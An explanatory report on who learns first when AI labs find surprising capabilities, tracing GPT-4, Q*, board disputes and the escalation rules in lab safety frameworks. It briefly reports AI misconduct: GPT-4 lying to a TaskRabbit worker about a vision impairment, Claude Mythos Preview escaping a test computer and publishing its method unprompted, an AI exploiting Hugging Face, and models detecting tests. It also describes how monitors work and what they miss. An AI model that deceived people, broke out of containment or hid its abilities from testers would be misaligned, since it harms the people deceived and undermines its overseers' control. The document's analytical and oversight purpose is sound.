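# Who learns first when an AI lab finds a surprising model capability

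## What a surprising capability is and who can be told about it

A surprising capability is an ability that an AI model's developers did not predict, or expected only at a much lower level. These developers are called labs, and they are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab trains a model on very large amounts of text and other data, tests it, usually has its own staff use it, and then decides whether to offer it to customers. Someone may discover a surprising capability at any point in this process. Whoever notices it first knows something that most colleagues, the lab's directors, the government and the public do not, and has to decide whether to tell them.

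A model can surprise the lab that made it because its abilities come from training, rather than from programmers writing them in one by one. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model (its weights) so that it predicts its data better, and researchers track the size of its errors, or "loss". Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as a lab adds data and computing power, so researchers can forecast it before they commit to an expensive run. Individual skills often don't follow such a curve, as *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described early on. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so nobody can foresee it just by extending the smaller models' results. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) gives examples that include unscrambling words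 and answering questions in Farsi. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes training a larger model as "buying a mystery box", because the lab can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but not of which ones.

Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a claim of emergence assumes that the ability is new and general, that the model has not just memorised the answers from its training data, that simpler models lack the ability, and that the data and the model's size gave no reason to expect it. Few claims can meet all these conditions. For tracing who told whom, it is enough that the ability exceeded what the developers expected at the time. Outsiders would struggle to check even this, because labs do not usually publish their forecasts and may have reasons to sound more or less surprised than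 their researchers were.

### Capabilities, incidents, breaches and flaws

News of a surprising capability often comes mixed with other news, such as a behavioural incident, in which a model does something its developers or users did not want, or a security breach, in which a person or program gets into systems or data without permission. A model may also find a flaw in someone else's software, and that news is at least as much about the software as about the model.

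In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model Astra had built a chain of attacks that escaped a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Building such an attack is a capability, which a model can show while doing exactly what its testers want. The weaknesses Astra used are flaws in the software, and after its makers fix them, Astra is just as able to look for others. A browser company needs the details of the flaws quickly but doesn't need to know much about the model, while a government that wants to know what attackers will soon be able to do needs to hear about the model.

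One event can belong under several of these headings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a sealed test computer. The model succeeded, which revealed a capability. It then posted details of the method on public websites without being asked, which was a behavioural incident. Similarly, when OpenAI's AI exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the incident was a breach for Hugging Face and, for OpenAI, also a matter of how its models behave. The public can also confuse separate events. When OpenAI published its first notice on Astra in August 2026, soon after the Hugging Face incident, it had to state that Astra was not involved in that incident.

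The label matters because different rules attach to each kind of event. California's SB 53 (2025), a state law whose text the policy archive AGORA carries, obliges developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and death or injury results;
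- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A model that is found to be able to plan a major cyberattack, but has not used the ability, fits none of them. This is in tension with the legislature's own findings, which present incident reporting as a way for government to respond when dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge". The state may still learn about such a model, because large developers must send it regular confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The OECD, in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), similarly defines an AI incident as an actual harm and an AI hazard as a potential one. Under those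 definitions, a newly found capability is at most a hazard until a person or the model uses it to cause harm.

### Where a surprise can appear, and who is watching

The earliest signs come from training, when researchers save copies of the unfinished model and test them. What Anthropic saw at this stage in Claude Mythos Preview led it to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely. Automated monitors may also detect something before any person does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small unit of text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed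 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These monitors look for conduct such as unauthorised access or data theft, so they would probably miss a model that had become much better at chemistry.

New skills are more likely to show up in evaluations, the structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The lab's testing staff and the specialists it hires, such as biologists or security experts, may therefore know about an ability before most of the lab's managers. But they mainly find the abilities they thought to look for. *Frontier AI Regulation* pointed out that a general-purpose model could excel at so many tasks that testing them all is close to impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, adds that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model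 will be in practice. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

Then the lab deploys the model internally, meaning that its own staff and systems use it before or without public release. Employees give the model real work over long sessions that tests struggle to imitate, and software screens the records. Outsiders see almost nothing of this. Yet in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and think some may never leave them. Definitions of internal deployment vary. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or upkeep of the lab's infrastructure, even if the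 public can use it too. They argue that a narrower definition would leave out many models that do safety-critical work.

Some labs also give outsiders access to a model before release, known as pre-deployment access. The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Private organisations do similar work. Outside testers usually have less time with a model than the lab's staff, but they bring their own tests and have no stake in the launch date. They can also examine the lab's defences. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

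Public use is the last stage, and it can reveal abilities that the model had all along. Users discovered that they could markedly improve a language model's answers, without retraining it, by asking it to reason step by step. Customers also connect models to new tools or train them further on their own data, and either can add abilities that the lab never tested. When a discovery happens at this stage, the usual order is reversed, and someone outside the lab knows before the lab does. The lab may therefore learn of a capability long after its model acquired it.

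### Who can be told, and what they can do about it

The research team closest to the finding can repeat the test, try other versions of the model and look for mundane explanations, such as a grading error or test questions that leaked into the training data. But the team often cannot judge what the result means outside its field, and it may not have the authority to restrict a model that colleagues are using. In those cases it needs to escalate the finding, which means passing it up to people who can act on it.

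Safety and security leads can limit access, demand more tests and measure the finding against the lab's safety framework. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or reviews. In OpenAI's framework, a "Critical" capability is one that could open up unprecedented ways of causing severe harm. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings and colleagues comment, then a Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the model changes the company's assessment of risk. Thresholds help because they give staff a defined standard for judging a remarkable result. But they cover only the fields the lab chose beforehand,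 typically biology, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research, so a leap in pure mathematics may fall outside all of them.

Executives can postpone a release, halt a costly training run, or authorise a call to the government, while safety staff can usually only recommend these steps. Executives are also responsible for the commercial plan that the finding may disrupt. The board of directors can question that plan and, in an extreme case, replace the chief executive. But the board depends on others for information, and directors who hear only from the executives cannot easily check them.

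Outside the lab, government testers can compare the finding with what they have seen in other companies' models and alert agencies that hold secret intelligence or run public systems. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an American early-warning system with three roles. Finders notice a capability with both harmful and beneficial uses, a government coordinator sorts the reports, and defenders act on them. Governments can secure weak points in society, change domestic policy and deal with other countries, which no lab can do alone.

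Affected companies can fix their own products, which a government generally cannot do for them. The established practice in security work is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. The proposal would apply this practice to capabilities and include firms that rent out computing power. These firms could tighten security, keep records and help enforce rules.

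The public is the audience furthest from the lab. It includes independent researchers who can check a lab's claims, voters and legislators who can change the law, and organisations too small to be on anyone's list of partners. It also includes rival labs and criminals, and a lab can't take back information once it is public. Labs usually inform the public through a system card, which reports a model's test results and safety findings and normally appears at release. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report of this sort when they deploy a new model, but it defines deployment as making the model available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the lab doesn't need one.

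People closer to the lab don't always learn of a capability first. A supplier may hear before the board does, and a leak can reach outsiders before people closer to the lab. When OpenAI disclosed its early findings about Astra on 7 August 2026, it told a news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Reasons to tell early and reasons to wait

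The main argument for disclosing quickly is that defenders need time. Other developers tend to reproduce a capability that one lab has reached, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) put the usual lag at one to two years. If a lab keeps quiet until release, hospitals, banks and software makers lose some of that time to prepare. Early disclosure also lets outsiders catch mistakes in the lab's assessment and leaves a record they can later use to check what the lab said and did.

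Early reporting also risks false alarms. First results are often provisional, and a lab that reports every one may obscure the few that matter. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* warns that vague definitions could lead companies to over-report to protect themselves from liability, or to under-report if they fear the law won't protect a given report. One way around the problem is to disclose the uncertainty. In August 2026, while tests were still running, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. By September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Governments face a similar choice, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": policy made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave societies exposed.

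The risk of theft is a reason both to disclose a capability and to keep it secret. Spies or criminals can steal a model before its release, so a lab can't be sure that it alone has a capability just because it hasn't released it. But thieves can learn from an announcement which lab to target, and details about safeguards may help them get past those safeguards.

Competition mostly discourages labs from disclosing what they find. Charnock and colleagues note that facts about an unreleased model can reveal a lab's research strategy, and that news that a lab has shifted much of its computing power to internal use could push rivals to speed up their own work. Admitting that a model works with little human oversight may also attract regulators' attention. They propose that labs publish summaries for the public, share details with regulators and trusted outside reviewers under confidentiality,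 and in some cases delay publication briefly. They concede that a lab would still risk regulators or reviewers disliking what they read.

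## OpenAI from GPT-4 to the Q* reports, 2022 to 2024

Despite competition, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 had been trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet could write coherent paragraphs and, in a rudimentary way, translate, summarise and answer questions. OpenAI feared misuse, so it published a much smaller version as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". MIT Technology Review reported that this version was 8% of the full size and that one about a quarter of the full size followed in May, while selected research institutions studied the full model. By August, when OpenAI released a version about half the full size, it had spoken with five organisations that had replicated GPT-2, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI released the full model in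 November. The staged release gave the public nine months to prepare, but the announcement also showed other researchers what was possible, and some of them built their own versions.

When OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, it made no public announcement, and no law required American labs to report what a new model could do. For about seven months, people learned what GPT-4 could do mainly because OpenAI chose to show them.

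### Who had seen GPT-4 before March 2023

Some OpenAI staff knew roughly how well GPT-4 would perform on some measures before it was finished. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they predicted its final loss shortly after the training run began by fitting a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, to results from smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. L is the loss, C is the computing power, and c is the error that more computing power cannot remove. Before training ended, they also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest. Both forecasts were accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

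OpenAI said some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a reasoning test on which models had been getting worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The forecasters therefore knew early about GPT-4's coding ability but had much less idea what else it would be able to do.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and its staff had already run safety tests on unfinished versions. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, received the model that summer. Microsoft staff found it much more powerful than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and began exploring how to build it into the Bing search engine.

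Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, saw the model soon afterwards. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, he recalls that he had been meeting OpenAI's team since 2016 and in mid-2022 challenged them to train an AI to pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American students take for college credit, without training it on the specific questions. He expected this to take two or three years. In September the team showed him the model, which answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the top mark.

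Gates calls the model only "GPT", but the date and score fit GPT-4, which also got a 5 in OpenAI's published results. GPT-3.5 got a 4 on the same exam in those results, so someone who had followed the earlier models closely would probably have been less astonished than Gates was. A capability can therefore surprise an influential visitor more than the people who built the model.

From August OpenAI also recruited outside experts as red teamers, people who look for a system's flaws by thinking like an attacker. More than 50 took part, from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. Some of their findings would have interested a government. They found that GPT-4 shortened research into unconventional weapons compared with search engines, in some cases by several hours. One red teamer connected it to chemistry tools and, starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, found alternative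 compounds that were on sale. The same method could have worked for dangerous compounds.

OpenAI chose these experts for their previous research or experience. It acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking, Western countries and that its choices favoured risks already familiar to academics and AI companies. It also asked forecasters with good track records whether the launch would speed up competition between labs. They predicted that waiting another six months, and publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3, would reduce that effect. OpenAI had by then spent six months on safety work, and it released the model anyway.

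The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had early access to GPT-4 but never received the final version that the public got. It tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In one exercise the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it had were ineffective at copying themselves. But it could not train them further for the task, and the final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI's own staff tested the final version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, and OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test it too before anyone could judge it reliably.

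| Group | First knowledge of GPT-4's abilities | Delay after training ended | Lead over public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research staff | Forecasts and tests during training | None | More than seven months |
| Microsoft | Summer 2022 | Little or none | About seven months |
| Outside red teamers | From August 2022, as each joined | From a few weeks to several months | Up to about seven months |
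| Bill Gates | September 2022 | About a month | About six months |
| OpenAI's outside directors | No clear date | Unknown | Unknown |
| The public | 14 March 2023 | About seven months | None |

The public then received GPT-4 and the news of its abilities together, whereas in 2019 it had heard about GPT-2's abilities before getting the model. OpenAI published test results, including a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. It withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

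### What the directors knew

OpenAI's board supervised the chief executive, Sam Altman, so it needed this information more than almost anyone outside the research team. Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were informed members of the board, but the directors who did not work at OpenAI, including the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, could be left uninformed. Nathan Labenz, one of the GPT-4 red teamers, had the impression that the board had not tried the model before its early release and did not know how easily users could get round its safeguards. His impression may not apply to every director.

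In May 2024, Toner said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter, as reported in Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. ChatGPT ran on older technology than GPT-4, and the surprise was how many people wanted it, so the launch did not test whether OpenAI would report a surprising capability. Still, Gates had seen a stronger model perform two months before the directors learned about ChatGPT.

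Altman did write to the board about other plans. In an email of 1 October 2022, he proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before a competitor did, partly to discourage others from releasing similar models. The email later emerged in court, and the software developer Simon Willison has quoted it. If Toner is right, the board heard about this possible product in October but not about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched eight weeks later.

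Fortune (2024) reported that, beyond the one launch, she accused Altman of "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and, in some cases, lying. She also said that he had given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by the time she spoke, replied that he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He pointed to an outside law firm's review, which had found that concerns about product safety were not behind the earlier board's decision to dismiss Altman. That finding addresses the directors' motives but leaves open whether they had received accurate information.

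### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a formal review process called the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the two companies had set capability thresholds for reviewing a model before its first release or its use in another product. The review was partly meant to discover what the model could do. Microsoft dated the process to 2021 and listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed. So at least one written rule existed in this period, and the later disputes are mostly about whether people followed it.

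In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relates Farrow's summary of the earliest case, in which Altman assured his board in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

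A second dispute is about whether Microsoft gave GPT-4 to Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on forecasts for GPT-4, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval. He said the safety board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

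Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. His mention of a predecessor seems to conflict with Microsoft's statement that the joint process began in 2021, although the process may be older than the board's name. In 2023 Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020.

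Microsoft changed its account after the *New Yorker* investigation and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leadership at the time, so it is unclear whether Altman knew about the test when the board met. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, Windows Central reported. If Microsoft's later account is correct, some members of the public in India were using GPT-4 before at least one OpenAI director knew about the test.

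In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that Altman had told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*). The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, and the verdict did not settle what Altman had told Murati.

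Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation, but this is still one person's account of a conversation. If the testimony is accurate, even the executive in charge of technology had been relying on Altman's word about whether a model needed review. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI has since given a committee of directors the power to request that a release be delayed, and Altman is no longer on that committee.

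### The reported letter about Q*

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Just after his return, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, that several staff researchers had written to the directors about a powerful discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. Two unnamed sources described the letter as a key development before the dismissal. Hetzner (2023), summarising the story in Fortune, wrote that the discovery came from a secret project called Q* and was said to involve solving grade-school mathematics problems.

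A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Neither the board's stated reason nor Toner's later complaints about withheld information depend on a scientific breakthrough. Both accounts of the letter come from anonymous sources, so it is reasonable to treat the letter as unproven and its influence on the dismissal as doubtful.

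There is better evidence for the project, because later reporting followed it under another name. It is harder to tell what about it alarmed anyone. GPT-4 had already correctly answered 92% of the questions in one collection of grade-school math problems, after training that included some of the collection's practice material, so another model reaching that level would not have been news inside OpenAI. If researchers were worried, it was more likely because of how Q* reached its answers or how quickly it was improving. Outsiders had no test results, so they guessed, largely from the name "Q*".

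If the letter existed, the people who wrote it bypassed OpenAI's managers and went to the board, the only body that could overrule those managers. The public then learned of the warning through a leak, but did not see the evidence behind it.

### Strawberry and the national security officials

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI demonstrated Q*, by then called "Strawberry", to US national security officials. Palazzolo reported this in August in the technology publication The Information (*OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds*), citing a person with direct knowledge of the meetings. OpenAI was by then using Strawberry to help develop its next large model, Orion. In September it released o1-preview, the first public model from this line of work.

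The officials therefore saw the technology weeks or a few months before customers could use it, but more than six months after the name Q* had appeared in the press. They may have had earlier, unreported briefings. In *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*, McKay connected the meetings with OpenAI's recent promise to give the government early access to new models. But a demonstration gives only limited access, because the company chooses what to show. Officials may learn that a capability exists without being able to find out where it fails or what else the model can do.

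### Disclosure through personal relationships

Telling existing contacts was quick and could bring in useful outside judgement. Gates, for example, chose the exam himself and had an independent expert mark it. OpenAI could also share early results without alerting every competitor, as it had done with GPT-2.

But personal ties were a poor guide to who needed to know. Gates had a long relationship with OpenAI's team but, unlike the outside directors, no responsibility for overseeing it. The directors sometimes got news informally too, as when McCauley heard about the Indian test after a meeting, but only if somebody happened to mention it to them.

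A personal conversation also did not oblige anyone to act. In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company. Toner was in a stronger position when she doubted what Altman had told the board about the safety panel, because the panel's approvals were supposed to be in writing and she could ask to see them.

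## The escalation rules that labs have written for themselves

Toner could ask for the panel's paperwork because OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that a panel would review new models. Labs began publishing broader rules in 2023. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) appeared that September, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These safety frameworks set out who examines a worrying test result, who decides how to respond and who else is told. The labs can rewrite their own rules, although California now requires large developers to follow the framework they publish.

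How firmly a rule binds a lab depends largely on its verb. "We will" creates a duty, "we aim to" states an intention, and "we may" leaves the lab free to choose. Even a duty can be weak if it starts only after the lab reaches some conclusion, for instance that a model is "significantly" more dangerous than earlier ones, because the lab can't be late until it reaches that conclusion.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

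Anthropic used to commit to a fixed response when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy paired each capability level with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the next set in place in time. A tester who reported that a model had crossed a threshold was therefore also telling managers to strengthen their protections or stop.

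Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that arrangement. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits Anthropic to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in a few situations, for example if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

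In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report, which covers what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. The company must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms even if other labs' models are similar. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report assesses Anthropic's models together and can include models the company never releases.

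Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. Much of the rewording concerned the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard because the gains multiply. If labs normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and two years of progress in one would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic compares the pace with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

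In July Anthropic added that the threshold does not count as crossed if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. That may be reasonable, but it means no single test result can show whether the threshold has been crossed. Someone has to judge a trend and estimate what would have happened without the tools. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a thezvi commentary on the company's August 2026 report, expects labs to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't. The commentary favours honouring the thresholds as written, because the original idea was to agree on the response before anyone had a reason to argue with it.

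### How a finding moves through Anthropic

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. They must ask colleagues for criticism and will "usually" ask trusted outsiders too, which is closer to an intention than a requirement. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

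The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the directors, are told next. The chief executive and the officer must "promptly" send them the decision, the report and the internal criticism, so the directors normally hear after the decision has been made. However, the board and the Trust must both approve any decision that rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks other labs are already creating. This stricter rule is sensible, since a lab under commercial pressure could use that argument to justify almost anything.

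Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to brief the Trust regularly on model training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses, so the Trust could learn of a surprising capability well before it receives a finished report. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report. But the briefing requirement doesn't specify how often Anthropic must brief the Trust, and Anthropic has no explicit duty to notify the Trust when a single result surprises its researchers.

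At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, and nearly everyone else on the staff gets a version with minimal redactions. Until July, the policy promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a fast-growing company. Employees who read the full report can object if the published version hides something important.

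When the public learns about a model that Anthropic uses only internally depends on the company's judgement of its risks. A Risk Report must cover such a model if Anthropic determines that it could pose risks from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" automatically meets this threshold. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

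If an employee notices in January that an internal model can do far more research alone than anyone expected, and the experts don't conclude until March that the risk is significantly higher, Anthropic can publish in April and still meet the 30-day deadline, which runs from their conclusion. No clause limits how long the experts may take, and an outsider who doesn't know when they reached their conclusion can't check whether Anthropic met the deadline.

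The rule for internal models covers only misalignment and automated research, so an internal model that became much better at designing biological weapons would not trigger an off-cycle analysis on that ground alone. Biological and chemical risks would count if Anthropic released the model. The main text of version 3.0 referred more broadly to "significant risks" beyond those of the public models.

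Governments have no regular place in this sequence. In the older policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed protections above the second AI Safety Level, but version 3.4 has no equivalent. Anthropic plans to give policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the most serious biological and chemical threats, though these would not necessarily include information about the model that raised the concern. Anthropic can tell officials more, and other agreements and laws may require it to.

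### What the August 2026 Risk Report revealed

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 disclosed Model 2, an internal model that the company had no plans to release and that the public might otherwise never have heard of. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it "heavily" for coding and other work. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. On a general index of capability, however, its lead equalled only about a month of normal progress.

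The report also contained news that embarrassed the company. Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounted. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". thezvi had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a good deal in this one that it could have kept to itself.

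External review was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that one section for METR, using only the internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. A full external review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Trust could have asked for a full review in August but did not.

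News can also reach the public between Risk Reports. In April 2026, Anthropic published a separate risk analysis of Claude Mythos Preview and judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 repeated the August change to "low". Anthropic attributed that change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### The 14-day wait

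In November 2026 Anthropic added a rule that, for the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included this rule among the steps that Anthropic would take voluntarily. It also argued that the industry needed to slow down without stopping, and set out principles for legislation.

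The wait could give news of a surprising finding time to spread. Testers get two weeks to discover what the model can do, and managers, directors or outside evaluators may hear about it before the model has contributed to its successor. Anthropic's review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours. But the new rule restricts only how the model is used, and does not require Anthropic to tell anyone anything during the two weeks. Staff may still use the model for other work. Someone also has to decide quickly which models advance the frontier.

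Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and its wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he suggests for a law. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the difference to pressure on labs from investors and competitors, and reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and in those terms he thinks Anthropic is proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85.

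Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses his group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These forecasts are uncertain, but Lifland also sees some value in practising the technique now. For disclosure, I think the practice may matter more than the delay, because a lab used to a fixed gap between training and use has a natural time to tell others what it has found.

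### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI puts more people between the tester and the chief executive. Its April 2025 framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework requires OpenAI to test every frontier model it plans to release. OpenAI must also test agents that only its staff use if they can do substantially more than earlier AI. Staff run automated tests first and may add slower "deep dives" with human experts.

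The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from different parts of the company. The group assesses whether the model has reached the "High" or "Critical" level and recommends safeguards. High means the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. If a severe risk develops quickly, staff can ask the group to treat a report as urgent, and its chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with the executives.

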